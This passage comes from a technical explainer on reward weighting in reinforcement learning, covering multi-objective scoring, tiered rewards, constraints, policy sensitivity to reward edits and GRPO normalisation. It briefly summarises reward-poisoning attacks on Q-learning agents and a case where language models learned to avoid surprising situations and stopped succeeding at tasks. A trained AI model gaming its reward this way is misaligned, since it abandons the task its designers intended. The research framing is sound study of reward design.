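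Let a and b be the nonnegative weights on rides in A and B. The balanced outcome scores a + b. To match (3, 0), it needs a + b ≥ 3a, so b ≥ 2a. To match (0, 2), it needs a + b ≥ 2b, so a ≥ b. Both conditions hold only if a and b are zero. As b rises relative to a, the taxi therefore switches directly from serving only A to serving only B when b = 1.5a.

On a plot of the outcomes, (1, 1) lies below the straight line from (3, 0) to (0, 2), and a point below such a line never has the highest weighted sum. Yet the balanced outcome is Pareto-optimal among the three, because neither of the others is at least as good on both counts and better on one. Roijers and colleagues apply this to a mine owner who prefers a site with some of both minerals to two richer sites with only one each. If no prices make the mixed site the most valuable, the owner's preference can't be expressed as a weighted sum.

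An agent that can choose at random can do better than (1, 1). A taxi that serves only A on 40% of days and only B on the other 60% averages 1.2 rides in each neighbourhood. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that with random policies the possible value vectors fill a convex shape with flat faces, and that positive weights can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, whereas some may be unreachable when policies must be deterministic.

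Even so, weights give poor control over random policies. At b = 1.5a, serving only A, serving only B and every mixture of the two get the same score, so the agent has no reason to choose the 40:60 mixture over the others. That mixture is also balanced only on average, because each day one neighbourhood gets no taxi.

Weighted sums miss more trade-offs on some tasks than on others. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) reports a test in which the planner ran 101 weighted sums for 30 seconds each. A single 30-second search that kept every non-dominated path covered the trade-offs better, with 124 distinct solutions. The test shows how large the loss can be, but not how common it is in reinforcement learning, because it used a path-planning problem chosen for having outcomes that weighted sums can't reach.

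### Scoring totals non-linearly

A non-linear score can rank the balanced outcome highest. Peng and colleagues use Nash social welfare, which for two terms is the square root of their product. This score is 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for the other two outcomes.

Another option is Tchebycheff scoring, which keeps adjustable weights. It measures how far each term falls short of its best possible total, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and minimises the largest result. The taxi's best possible totals are 3 rides in A and 2 in B. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.8 for (1, 1) and 1.2 for each of the other outcomes, so the method selects (1, 1). Qiu and colleagues prove that this method can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, whether or not policies may be random. But their learning algorithms work only for random policies, and they leave finding efficient algorithms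 for deterministic policies as an open problem.

*Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026) makes the same comparison for path planning, where a weighted maximum, unlike a weighted sum, can reach every Pareto-optimal path. The paper proves that it is NP-hard to find the weighted sum that best approximates a given weighted maximum, so no known algorithm does this efficiently in every case.

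As the first section noted, the Bellman equation generally fails when scoring is non-linear. Suppose the score is the product of two totals, and the agent can choose between a future worth (1, 1) and one worth (10, 0). Judged on the future alone, the first is better, with a product of 1 against 0. But if the agent has already collected (0, 10), the final totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), so the second is better, with a product of 100 against 11.

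A table with one row per location is therefore no longer enough. To reach (1, 1), the taxi has to serve a ride in A in the first slot and leave A in the second, so it needs different actions in the same place. Peng and colleagues restore a form of the Bellman equation by adding the accumulated totals and the time remaining to the state. This multiplies the number of rows, so their algorithm rounds the totals to a grid. They prove a bound on the resulting error for smooth scoring functions and a fixed number of terms.

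### Spacing rewards into tiers

Designers sometimes try to make one term in a weighted sum take priority over another by giving it a very large weight. How large the weight must be depends on the environment. In the robot's building, any wB above 4wT makes the robot prefer the long route to the short one, because breaking a vase never saves more than four steps. If the long route were 40 steps longer than the short one, wB would have to exceed 40wT.

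Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, propose a spacing that needs no knowledge of distances or transition probabilities. They consider tasks with goal states, obstacle states and background states, where reaching a goal or an obstacle ends the run. The rewards for the three kinds of state act as weights on the visits to each. With a discount factor γ, the rule is

r_obstacle < r_background / (1 − γ) < r_goal

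The middle quantity is the total reward for wandering through background states forever. Reaching the goal must be worth more than this total, and hitting an obstacle must be worth less.

The proof is based on the effect of a delay. A run that reaches the goal at step t collects t discounted background rewards and then γ^t r_goal. Arriving one step later changes the total by γ^t [r_background − (1 − γ) r_goal], which is negative under the rule. The same algebra shows that hitting an obstacle one step later raises the total. If one policy is at every time at least as likely as another to have reached the goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and these probabilities differ at some time, it must score higher. The highest-scoring policy therefore can't be worse than another in this sense.

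Rewards in the right order can still produce a bad policy. Zhou and colleagues sampled 1,000 reward functions for a small grid with a lava square, all with lava below background and background below the goal. In 90.5% of cases, the best policy under the sampled reward was worse than some other policy at both reaching the goal and avoiding lava, in the sense just described. One such reward function gives −1 for lava, −0.9 for background and 0 for the goal. With γ = 0.9, wandering forever has a return of −9, while entering the lava gives only −1 and ends the run.

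The guarantee is weaker than strict priority, since an agent with tiered rewards may still accept some extra risk of lava for a better chance of reaching the goal quickly. Tiered rewards also have to span a wide range. For tasks with more than three tiers, the rule makes all rewards zero or negative, and each penalty must be more than 1/(1 − γ) times the next mildest. With γ = 0.9 and six tiers, the top tier's reward is 0 and the heaviest penalty must be more than 10,000 times the lightest. In one of the image-based tasks, where the authors rescaled all rewards to between −1 and 0, performance fell as they increased the number of tiers beyond five. They attribute this to the rewards of the better tiers becoming too close to zero to tell apart.

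### A limit in place of a weight

If the owner wants to cap breakages, the most direct approach is to state the cap as a constraint. The agent then maximises some terms while keeping others within limits. Roijers and colleagues point out that these limits take priority by definition, because any policy that breaks one ranks below every policy that meets them all.

Suppose the owner sets wT = 1, drops the vase penalty and allows at most 0.5 expected breakages per episode. Without the penalty, the short route earns 10 − 2 = 8 and the long route earns 10 − 6 = 4. The limit allows the robot to take the short route at most half the time, so the best policy is to choose each route with probability 0.5, for an average of 6. If the owner required a deterministic policy, the robot would have to take the long route and earn 4.

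The limit on breakages implies a weight on them, the Lagrange multiplier λ. Subtracting λ points per breakage and adding 0.5λ for the allowance gives the long route a total of 4 + 0.5λ, the short route 8 − 0.5λ, and staying 0.5λ. For any λ of zero or more, the highest of these totals is at least as large as what the constrained robot can earn, because a policy within the limit loses at most 0.5λ for breakages and gains 0.5λ from the allowance. The tightest bound comes from the λ that minimizes the highest total, which is λ = 4. Both routes then total 6, the same as the constrained optimum.

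So the implied breakage weight is 4, exactly the switching point wB = 4wT. This is also the rate at which loosening the limit increases the robot's reward, so allowing another 0.1 expected breakages would gain it 0.4 points. But setting wB = 4 in an ordinary weighted sum doesn't reproduce the policy, because both routes then score the same. A robot that always takes the short route is also optimal, even though it causes twice the permitted breakages. The robot always takes the short route at a weight of 3.9 and the long one at 4.1.

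Park and colleagues find the same problem when the aim is to maximise the smallest of several totals. They write the task as a linear program over how often the agent takes each action in each state, and the weights are the program's multipliers. In their example, one state offers three actions with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) per step. The first two actions tie under the correct weights of 0.5 and 0.5, so an agent that picks the highest-scoring action may choose the first every time and collect nothing on the second term. The best policy chooses between the first two actions at random with equal probability and averages 1.5 on each term. Entropy regularisation removes the ambiguity. With a temperature of 0.1, the agent takes each of the first two actions with probability 0.498, and this probability approaches 0.5 as the temperature falls.

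An algorithm can find the multiplier λ by trial and error, raising it when breakages exceed the limit and lowering it when they fall below. Suppose λ starts at 3.5 and changes by 0.4 times the excess after each round, and the robot always takes the best route for the current λ. It takes the short route for three rounds, while λ rises to 4.1. It then takes the long route, λ drops to 3.9, and the routes alternate from then on. Over many rounds, the average number of breakages approaches 0.5, although the policy in each round uses only one route.

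A limit on the expected number of breakages does not constrain any particular trip, and half the robot's trips still end with a broken vase. But the limit does keep expected breakages from rising when the owner changes other weights. If the owner raises wT to 2 and keeps the limit, the long route earns −2, so the robot takes the short route half the time and stays at the Dock otherwise. Expected breakages remain at 0.5, and the implied weight rises from 4 to 6. With a fixed vase penalty of 5, the same edit raised breakages from 0 to 1.

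## Why a small edit can change behaviour abruptly

With the vase penalty at 5, the robot's two routes earn the same score when the step penalty is 1.25. If the owner raises the step penalty from 1.24 to 1.26, the best achievable score falls only from 2.56 to 2.48, but the robot goes from breaking no vases to breaking one on every trip.

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, studies how a small reward change can alter a policy abruptly, covering rewards in general with language models as the main application. The reward determines the optimal Q-values, the Q-values determine the set of best actions in each state, and the policy picks from that set. A small change in the reward changes the Q-values only slightly, but it can change the set of best actions abruptly.

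### From rewards to Q-values

Take an endless task with a discount factor γ below 1. Let d be the largest change that an edit makes to the reward for any action in any state, and let D be the largest resulting change in any optimal Q-value. By the Bellman equation, a Q-value is an immediate reward, which changes by at most d, plus γ times the best next Q-value, which changes by at most D. So D ≤ d + γD, which rearranges to

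D ≤ d / (1 − γ)

If γ = 0.9 and each reward changes by at most 0.01, each optimal Q-value changes by at most 0.1. No smaller bound holds in general, because adding 0.01 to every reward raises every Q-value by exactly 0.1.

You can find a safe value of d for a weight edit by multiplying the size of each weight's change by the largest value its term can take in one step, then adding up the results. The robot's step term is 1 at every step, so raising wT by 0.01 gives d = 0.01. The robot's task has no discounting, so the number of steps left replaces 1/(1 − γ). At most five steps remain from the Fork, so the Q-values there change by at most 5d.

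### What happens at a tie

When a state offers finitely many actions, a small enough edit can't make a clearly worse action the best one, because all the Q-values move only slightly. But it can remove actions from the set of best ones. At wT = 1.25 and wB = 5, both routes are worth 3.75 from the Fork. Lowering wB to 4.99 makes the short route the only best action, and raising it to 5.01 makes the long route the only one. Xu identifies this sudden shrinking of the set as a primary cause of unstable policies. At a tie, the direction of an edit matters more than its size. Doubling all three weights keeps the routes tied, but changing one of them by 0.01 breaks the tie.

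Xu proves that the policy changes continuously with the reward when every state has exactly one best action under the current reward and under each reward close to it. For an action such as a steering angle, the best choice can then shift gradually. The robot can only take the short route or the long one, so continuity means that a small enough edit leaves its action table unchanged.

Where actions tie, the map from rewards to policies is discontinuous. The proof works backwards, by choosing the new Q-values first and then finding a reward that produces them:

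1. Take two actions that tie for best in some state. Raise the Q-value of one of them by a small amount ε and leave the other Q-values alone.
2. Rearrange the Bellman equation to recover the reward: R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[ max Q(s′, a′) ].
3. Compare this reward with the old one. The first part has changed by at most ε and the second by at most γε, so no reward has changed by more than (1 + γ)ε.
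4. The raised action is now the only best one in its state, so a policy that took the other action must switch, however small ε is.

When the robot's routes are tied, raising the Q-value of the short route by 0.01 takes it from 3.75 to 3.76. The recovered reward for taking the short route rises by 0.01. The recovered reward for leaving the Dock falls by 0.01, because the Q-value of leaving has to stay at 2.5 even though the value of the Fork has risen by 0.01.

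Choosing at random between tied actions doesn't remove the jump. A policy that picks uniformly among m tied actions takes each with probability 1/m, and after the edit it takes one of them with probability 1. With two actions, the robot goes from breaking a vase on half its trips to breaking one on all of them.

Even when a small edit changes behaviour abruptly, keeping the old policy loses little reward. The return of any fixed policy changes by at most d/(1 − γ), by the same argument as for Q-values. After an edit, the old best policy therefore earns at most 2d/(1 − γ) less than the new one. If the owner raises wT from 1.2 to 1.3 and the robot keeps taking the long route, it earns 2.2 instead of the 2.4 available on the short route. An owner who notices the switch in time can save the vase by keeping the robot on the long route and accepting 0.2 less reward.

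### Testing whether an action survives an edit

The Q-value bound gives a test that needs only the Q-values for the old weights. Call the gap between the best action in a state and the runner-up the best action's lead. In the worst case, the edit lowers the leader's Q-value by d/(1 − γ) and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. The greedy action, which is the one with the highest Q-value, therefore survives if

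lead > 2d / (1 − γ)

If each reward changes by at most 0.01 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, an action is guaranteed to remain the best choice in a state if its expected return was more than 0.2 above that of any alternative. With γ = 0.99, that lead must exceed 2 to give the same guarantee, because small changes can add up over a much longer future.

An action that fails the test may still remain the best one. At wT = 1 and wB = 5, the long route is worth 1 point more than the short one at the Fork. With five steps in place of 1/(1 − γ), the test guarantees that the long route stays best for any increase in wT below 0.1, but the switch actually happens at an increase of 0.25. The guaranteed range is smaller because the test covers cases where the two Q-values move in opposite directions, whereas a higher step penalty lowers both.

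The test can be much more cautious than this. Farsang and Szegletes (2021), in *Importance of Environment Design in Reinforcement Learning*, solved the Bellman equations exactly for a robot that collects empty cans, with γ = 0.9. When its battery is low, the robot can search, wait or recharge. Searching may drain the battery completely, and the robot then has to be rescued and receives a negative reward. Recharging is the best action until the rescue reward rises to about −0.67, where searching overtakes it. At a rescue reward of −1, their settings give recharging a lead of 0.13, so the test guarantees that recharging stays best only if rewards change by less than about 0.007. The rescue reward actually has to rise by 0.33, about 50 times as much, before the best action changes. The gap is large because the test assumes that every reward could change by the full amount, while a rescue follows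 only one of the three actions, and only some of the time.

The same threshold holds for an agent that is still learning. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) considered a Q-learning agent whose rewards an adversary can change by up to a fixed limit at every step. If the limit is below (1 − γ)/2 times the smallest lead in any state, the agent eventually settles on the original best policy whatever the adversary does. For this to hold, the learning rates must follow a suitable schedule and the agent must keep trying every action in every state.

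Zhang and colleagues also show that an adversary can force a switch with reward changes larger than (1 + γ)/2 times the lead to be overturned. For a lead of 0.2 and γ = 0.9, changes below 0.01 cannot cause a switch, while an adversary can force one with changes above 0.19. Between these sizes, the outcome depends on which rewards change. Editing a weight is less flexible than altering each reward separately, so even a change above 0.19 may leave the policy as it was.

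### Rewards that break ties

Designers can also use these abrupt changes deliberately. Xu proves that if two actions tie, an arbitrarily small change to the reward can make either one strictly better. In training language models, for example, designers often add a small bonus for the required format or a small penalty for length to break ties between equally correct answers.

Adding a term of this kind is the same as raising its weight from zero, and ties are common when a weight is zero. If the owner sets both wT and wB to zero, the two routes tie at 10 points each. Adding a step penalty of 0.01 then makes the robot go past the vase, while adding a vase penalty of 0.01 instead makes it go round. Similarly, when a language model is rewarded only for a correct final answer, all lines of reasoning that reach the answer tie.

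Xu uses this to interpret a study by Fu and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks raised the accuracy of the language model Qwen2.5-7B from 13.6% to 28.4%, while the share of queries on which it met every user constraint fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. The training reward gave constraints no weight, so a correct answer that ignored them received the same reward as one that followed them. This explains why training didn't push the model to follow instructions, but equal rewards alone don't imply that it would get worse at following them. Xu proposes adding a reward for following instructions to remedy the problem.

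The closest test of that idea is an experiment by Aggarwal and Welleck. Their model earned 1 point for a correct answer and lost 0.0003 points for each token (a word or part of a word) by which its reasoning missed a requested length. Xu reports that the trained models kept to the requested lengths and were more accurate than a baseline with a hard limit on tokens. But missing the length by 1,000 tokens subtracts 0.3 points, almost a third of the reward for a correct answer. A penalty that large can do more than break ties, because it may also give a less reliable short answer a higher expected reward than a long one.

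### Smoothing the jump with entropy

Entropy regularisation turns the jump into a slope. With a temperature τ, the best policy gives each action the probability

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

where the sum runs over all actions b in the state, and the Q-values include the expected bonus for future randomness. This formula is called a softmax. Actions with equal Q-values get equal probabilities, and a small lead gives an action only a slightly higher probability than its rival.

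Xu bounds the change in the policy by combining two facts. The regularised Q-values obey the same bound as before, so they change by at most d/(1 − γ). The softmax then converts a change of x in the Q-values into a change of at most x/(2τ) in the action probabilities. Together these give

change in probabilities ≤ d / (2τ(1 − γ))

The left side is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. With two actions, it is the size of the change in either action's probability. For γ = 0.9 and d = 0.01, the bound is 0.05 at a temperature of 1 and 0.5 at a temperature of 0.1. At a temperature of 0.01 it is 5, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't change by more than 1.

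The drawback of a smooth policy is that it regularly takes worse actions. At wT = 1 and wB = 5, the long route is worth 5 from the Fork and the short one 4. With a temperature of 1, the robot takes the short route with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 27%. An unregularised robot with the same weights never breaks a vase. The next table gives the probability of taking the short route at the Fork as the owner raises wT, with wB fixed at 5.

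| wT | No regularisation | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | below 0.001 | 0.27 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 1.25 | tie | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 1.5 | 1 | above 0.999 | 0.73 |

At a temperature of 1, raising wT from 1.2 to 1.3 adds only 10 percentage points to the chance of a broken vase, but the robot already breaks vases often at wT = 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the robot almost never breaks a vase at wT = 1, and the same edit adds 76 points. Xu describes the corresponding drawback in language models as a blurring of the output. A model with a smoothed policy may also fabricate content more often if the reward penalises fabrication too lightly.

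Language-model training more often uses a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. When two actions earn equal reward, this penalty also breaks the tie in favour of the one the reference model was more likely to choose. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) calculates the size of this effect for a model that either answers a question or abstains. If the policy is a table with a separate entry for each prompt, the log-odds of answering equal the reference log-odds plus m/β, where m is the reward advantage of answering and β is the penalty coefficient.

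With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.001, an advantage of 0.01 adds 10 to the log-odds of an action, which raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.99995. In a numerical check at this setting, the policy made the reward-maximising choice at every point on the test grid. The reference policy could still change the decision only within a range of advantages about 0.002 wide. Under a weak KL penalty, the policy therefore changes continuously, but so steeply near a tie that in practice the change looks like a jump.

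### An experiment with three reward models

Xu tested the theory on a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a model that handles text and images. The training prompts fell into three classes (safety, human values and general), and a separate reward model scored the answers in each class. Xu trained two copies on the same data in the same proportions, but slightly modified the safety reward model for the second. The two copies performed differently on a range of safety and human-value benchmarks outside the training data. Xu calls the differences significant and widespread, and takes them as strong evidence that the map from rewards to policies is brittle.

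The theory treats the three reward models as a single effective reward, a weighted average whose weights may depend on the prompt but stay fixed when the reward models change. If no reward model's output changes by more than d, the effective reward also changes by at most d, and the earlier bounds apply. Comparing the experiment with these bounds requires knowing d, but Xu describes the modification only as slight and doesn't measure how much it changed the scores. A modification that left most scores alone but reversed the scores for a few kinds of unsafe request could be described as slight and still make d large.

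The training method may also have enlarged small differences. The settings include eight sampled answers per prompt and group normalisation, which usually means subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its spread. If the eight answers would otherwise have tied, dividing by the spread can make a score difference of 0.001 influence training as strongly as a difference of 1. The trained model would then be sensitive to tiny changes in the reward because of the training algorithm, not the mechanism in the theorems.

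Training noise could also account for some of the difference. Xu describes no repeated runs of either setting, so the effect of the modification can't be separated from the variation between runs with identical rewards. Xu also writes that random batches and noisy gradient updates commonly cause drift during training and differences between runs. A third copy, trained with the original reward models but without about 200 ambiguous safety prompts, also performed very differently from the first. Xu interprets this as sensitivity to the data that shape the effective reward, but the same result would be expected if almost any disturbance to training, including a new random seed, changed the results. Xu obtained comparable training curves and final performance with two software frameworks, which is some evidence against this second explanation but doesn't show how much the benchmark scores vary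 between seeds.

Even a reliable difference between two models wouldn't establish a discontinuity, since a steep slope could produce the same two results. Because training included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, the theory itself would predict a steep slope near a tie. Running several seeds at each of a series of graded modifications would be a much better test, especially if behaviour differed more between neighbouring settings than between seeds. Xu acknowledges that the theory still lacks systematic, quantitative validation. The experiment is also only indirectly relevant to weight edits, because Xu changed the content of one reward term and left the weights alone.

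### How common ties are

Two policies with different value vectors have equal total reward only when the weights lie on a flat boundary in the space of weights, and a finite table has finitely many such boundaries. Weights drawn at random from a continuous range therefore have zero probability of lying on one.

The can-collecting robot follows this pattern. As Farsang and Szegletes raised the reward for waiting from −2 to 2, they found ties at only two values. At about 0.55, waiting overtook recharging in the low-battery state, and at 1 it overtook searching in the high-battery state. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, which deals with agents that face many different rewards, Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024) similarly report that the best policy usually changes gradually with the reward and jumps only occasionally. They present this as an observation and accept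 that one could contrive exceptions.

Designers, however, often choose round numbers and leave many weights at zero, so exact ties are more likely than with random weights. The delivery robot's routes, for example, tie exactly at wT = 1 and wB = 4, which a designer could easily choose. An edit can also cause a jump by crossing a tie, even if it doesn't start at one. The lead in each state shows how much room there is before a tie.

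Other ties come from the layout of the environment, and no weight edit can break them. Jueng notes that grid tasks routinely have several equally good actions in a state, and so counts a learned action as correct if it matches any of them. On an open grid, for example, going right and then down takes as many steps as going down and then right. If the delivery robot's building had a second vase-free corridor of the same length, both long routes would have the value vector (1, 6, 0), so they would score the same under every weighting. The reward in Xu's proof can separate these routes because it can favour a single action, which no combination of the three existing weights can do. The owner would need to add a reward term that differs between the corridors, such as noise level.

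Ties like this can also mislead an owner who retrains the robot after an edit. When two corridors are tied, the robot's choice depends on small errors in the learned Q-values, so it may switch corridors even though the edit gave it no reason to prefer either.

### Optimal and trained policies

Xu's theorems describe the best policy for a reward, but training may stop at a different one. The agent on Jueng's grid, for example, was already heading for the pits at a reward below the true switching point, so its behaviour jumped at a different weight from the one the theory gives. In other cases the behaviour may not jump at all. A robot that has never found the long route can't switch to it, however high the owner sets the vase penalty.

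The lead test has the same weakness when the Q-values come from training. If each estimate can be wrong by up to e, the estimated lead must exceed 2d/(1 − γ) + 2e. Even on Jueng's small grid, the largest error in any state's value averaged 0.34 at the end of training. An error of that size in both Q-values would add 0.68 to the required lead, more than three times the 0.2 needed for a reward change of 0.01 at γ = 0.9.

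## What weight changes do when a neural network is trained

Changing the reward weights can change which policy is best, but a neural network learns through many small updates and may never reach that policy. The policy it learns also depends on its starting parameters, which actions the agent tried, when training stopped and how the algorithm rescaled the rewards.

### Why training can miss the best policy

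Suppose a network controls the robot at the Fork and takes the long route with probability p. Policy-gradient methods, the usual way to train language models by reinforcement learning, make an action more likely when it earns more than the alternatives. On average, one update raises the log-odds of the long route by

η p(1 − p)(Q_long − Q_short)

where η is the learning rate. The factor p(1 − p) is tiny when the robot seldom tries the long route, so even a much better route gains ground slowly at first.

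Both robots start at p = 0.01, with wT = 1 and η = 1. With wB = 7, the long route leads by 3 points, and the network needs about 40 average updates to reach p = 0.5. With wB = 5, the lead is 1 point, and it needs about 110. If the designer stops both runs after 50 updates, the first robot takes the long route on 97% of trips and the second on 2%. Someone comparing the two would place the switching point between wB = 5 and wB = 7, although it is at 4. If both robots had started at p = 0.1, they would have differed little after 50 updates, because the second would have needed only about 14 to reach p = 0.5.

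Shared parameters can change the weight at which the policy switches. Suppose the building has another fork, where avoiding the vase takes ten extra steps instead of four. With an action table, the robot switches to the detour at wB = 4 at the first fork and wB = 10 at the second. If a network represents both forks identically, the robot must make the same choice at both, and it switches at wB = 7 if it meets them equally often. Most networks can eventually distinguish such states, but during training an update for one state still shifts the policy in similar ones.

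The effect of a weight also depends on how its term varies between sampled trips, because updates are computed from those trips. A term with the same value on every sampled trip can't favour any action, whatever its weight. Random variation in a term adds noise to the updates in proportion to the term's weight. If a slow lift adds anything from 0 to 20 steps to either route, raising wT also amplifies that noise, and the network must be trained on more trips before it learns the effect of the penalty for a broken vase.

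### How group normalisation cancels a weight

Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models, samples several answers to each prompt and compares them with one another. An answer with total reward Rᵢ gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

The mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the rest less likely.

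Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a well-formatted answer earns points equal to the format weight. The table compares two groups of four answers under two format weights.

| Group | Format weight | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct, two well formatted | 1 | 2, 2, 1, 1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| All correct, two well formatted | 0.01 | 1.01, 1.01, 1, 1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Two correct, one of each pair well formatted | 1 | 2, 1, 1, 0 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
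| Two correct, one of each pair well formatted | 0.01 | 1.01, 1, 0.01, 0 | +1.01, +0.99, −0.99, −1.01 |

When all four answers are correct, their rewards differ only in format, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the format weight, and cutting that weight to a hundredth of its value changes nothing. When correctness also varies, the lower weight makes format almost irrelevant, as the designer would expect.

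How much the format weight matters therefore depends on how often answers to the same prompt tie on correctness. Ties are common on very easy and very hard prompts, so format can gain influence as the model masters a task, even if its weight stays the same. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describe GRPO as an ordinary policy gradient that multiplies each prompt's contribution by one over the spread of its rewards. With a format weight of 0.01, that multiplier is 200 for the all-correct group and 2 for the mixed one. They add that GRPO maximises a definite function of the success rate when rewards take only two values, but that no such objective exists for other rewards. For most weighted sums, a designer therefore has no fixed objective from which to compute GRPO's switching points.

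Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows how much a small reward term can harm training. Language models played ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, and earned 10 points for success and nothing for failure. They also earned a small reward whenever their predictions of the next observation became more accurate. These extra rewards largely cancel over an episode and can't change its total reward by more than their weight, which was 0.1 in the main runs. But early in training, all four attempts at a task often failed, and the prediction reward then accounted for most of the variation in reward.

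Wang tried prediction weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were between 7 and 9 at every weight, with no trend. Every model ended with a success rate of 1% or less and almost perfect predictions, because it had learned to stay in situations where nothing surprising happened. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the success rate returned to the level of models trained without the prediction reward.

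Wang's proof of the cancellation applies only when the prediction reward varies much more than ε and much more than the other terms in the group, which included a penalty for invalid actions. Once the weight is small enough for ε and those terms to matter, reducing it further does weaken the prediction reward.

Group size also affects how much a change in reward weights alters the update. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two answers per prompt, the normalised advantages depend only on the sign of the difference in reward. Changing the weights then has no effect on the update unless it changes which answer scores higher.

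Normalisation can also magnify the small differences in total reward that remain when terms nearly cancel. At wT = 1 and wB = 4.01, the long route beats the short one by only 0.01 points, because the saving in breakages barely outweighs the extra steps. Yet a group containing both routes produces the same advantages as at wB = 7. This speeds up learning near a switching point, but it amplifies measurement errors just as much. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes how, when reward terms tend to cancel, the standard deviation of their sum can approach zero, and dividing by it turns noise into large advantages.

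### Changing the normalisation

The simplest correction, which worked for Wang, is to subtract the group mean and skip the division. The weights then count as written, but weights chosen for the old algorithm may be badly out of proportion. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this correction on language models learning to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs, the average share of correctly formatted outputs was 76% with standard GRPO and 0% without the division. *GDPO* interprets this as a sign of unstable training. The sixfold difference in range between the two rewards may also have contributed, since nothing compensated for it once the division was removed.

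Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward term within the group, applies the weights, adds the results and then normalises across the whole batch of prompts. In the all-correct group with a format weight of 0.01, the format advantages of ±1 become ±0.01. They stay small if answers to other prompts in the batch differ in correctness, but if the answers to each prompt are all equally correct, the batch normalisation scales them back up to ±1.

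GDPO did better than GRPO in the tool-calling test. For the smaller of two models, average accuracy over five runs was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and correct formatting was 80.7% compared with 76.3%. Other projects adopted per-term normalisation because their rewards had very different scales. *Two is better than one* (2026) found that when two rewards were added before normalising, the one based on the model's confidence contributed about ten times as much to the gradient as the other. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn sheet music into programs, notes that terms with high variance can override the designer's intended weights.

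Some arguments for per-term normalisation are weaker. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) argues that when models master the format early, the format reward dominates the accuracy reward. But subtracting the group mean removes any reward that every answer earns, so this can happen only while some answers still miss the format. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that adding rewards before normalising them gives the same advantage to answers with different trade-offs but equal totals. A designer who chose the weights deliberately may want this, because equal totals then mean equally good trade-offs.

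Per-term normalisation also makes the weights apply to differences measured in standard deviations instead of in steps and vases. Suppose every trip in a group starts at the Dock, and some take the short route while the rest take the long one. The short route takes fewer steps but breaks more vases, and after separate normalisation these two differences have the same size. The update therefore favours the long route whenever wB > wT, instead of wB > 4wT. At wT = 1 and wB = 2, the short route earns 6 points and the long one 4, but GDPO trains the robot to take the long one. A designer who switches to such a method has to choose the weights again.

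### A length reward that hardly responded to its weight

Liu and colleagues also varied a weight directly. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, on mathematics problems, with 1 point for a correct answer and a length reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. They set the weight on the length reward to 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, lowering the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points under either algorithm. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. They report averages over five runs for tool calling, but not for this sweep.

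They conclude that a model pursues the easier reward almost regardless of the weights. Another explanation may be that every length weight tested was high enough to make short answers earn more on average. If long reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer by g, this happens whenever the length weight exceeds g, the switching point. Before training, the model solved 55.4% of the AIME problems and exceeded the length limit on 85.6% of its answers. After GRPO training with equal weights, it solved 50.2% and exceeded the limit on 2.1%. Shortening the answers thus lowered accuracy by about 5 points, which would put the typical switching point near 0.05, well below every weight in the sweep. At a weight of 0.25, long reasoning would earn more only on problems where it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 25 points. The estimate is rough, because training may also have changed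 how well the model reasons at a given length.

Liu and colleagues then changed the length term itself, so that it rewarded only correct answers. Suppose a model solves a problem 50% of the time with a long answer and 30% with a short one. Under the original reward, the short answer scores higher on average when the length weight w is above 0.2. Under the new reward, the short answer scores 0.3(1 + w) on average, so w must be above 0.67, which is inside the tested range. The share of overlong answers now rose steadily as the weight fell. At equal weights, the new reward also raised AIME accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO. Both explanations predict these results. Measuring accuracy on each problem with short and long answers would help to distinguish them.

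### A simulated arm

The largest of these sweeps used a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* describes how Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) trained 517 policies for tasks such as pressing the button that matches a colour on a display. The reward combined a bonus for success, a penalty for the finger's distance from its target and, in some runs, a penalty for effort. For the button task, they began with seven random seeds per setting, which determine the network's starting values and other random choices. They reduced this to three or one for some reward combinations after seeing little variation in most settings.

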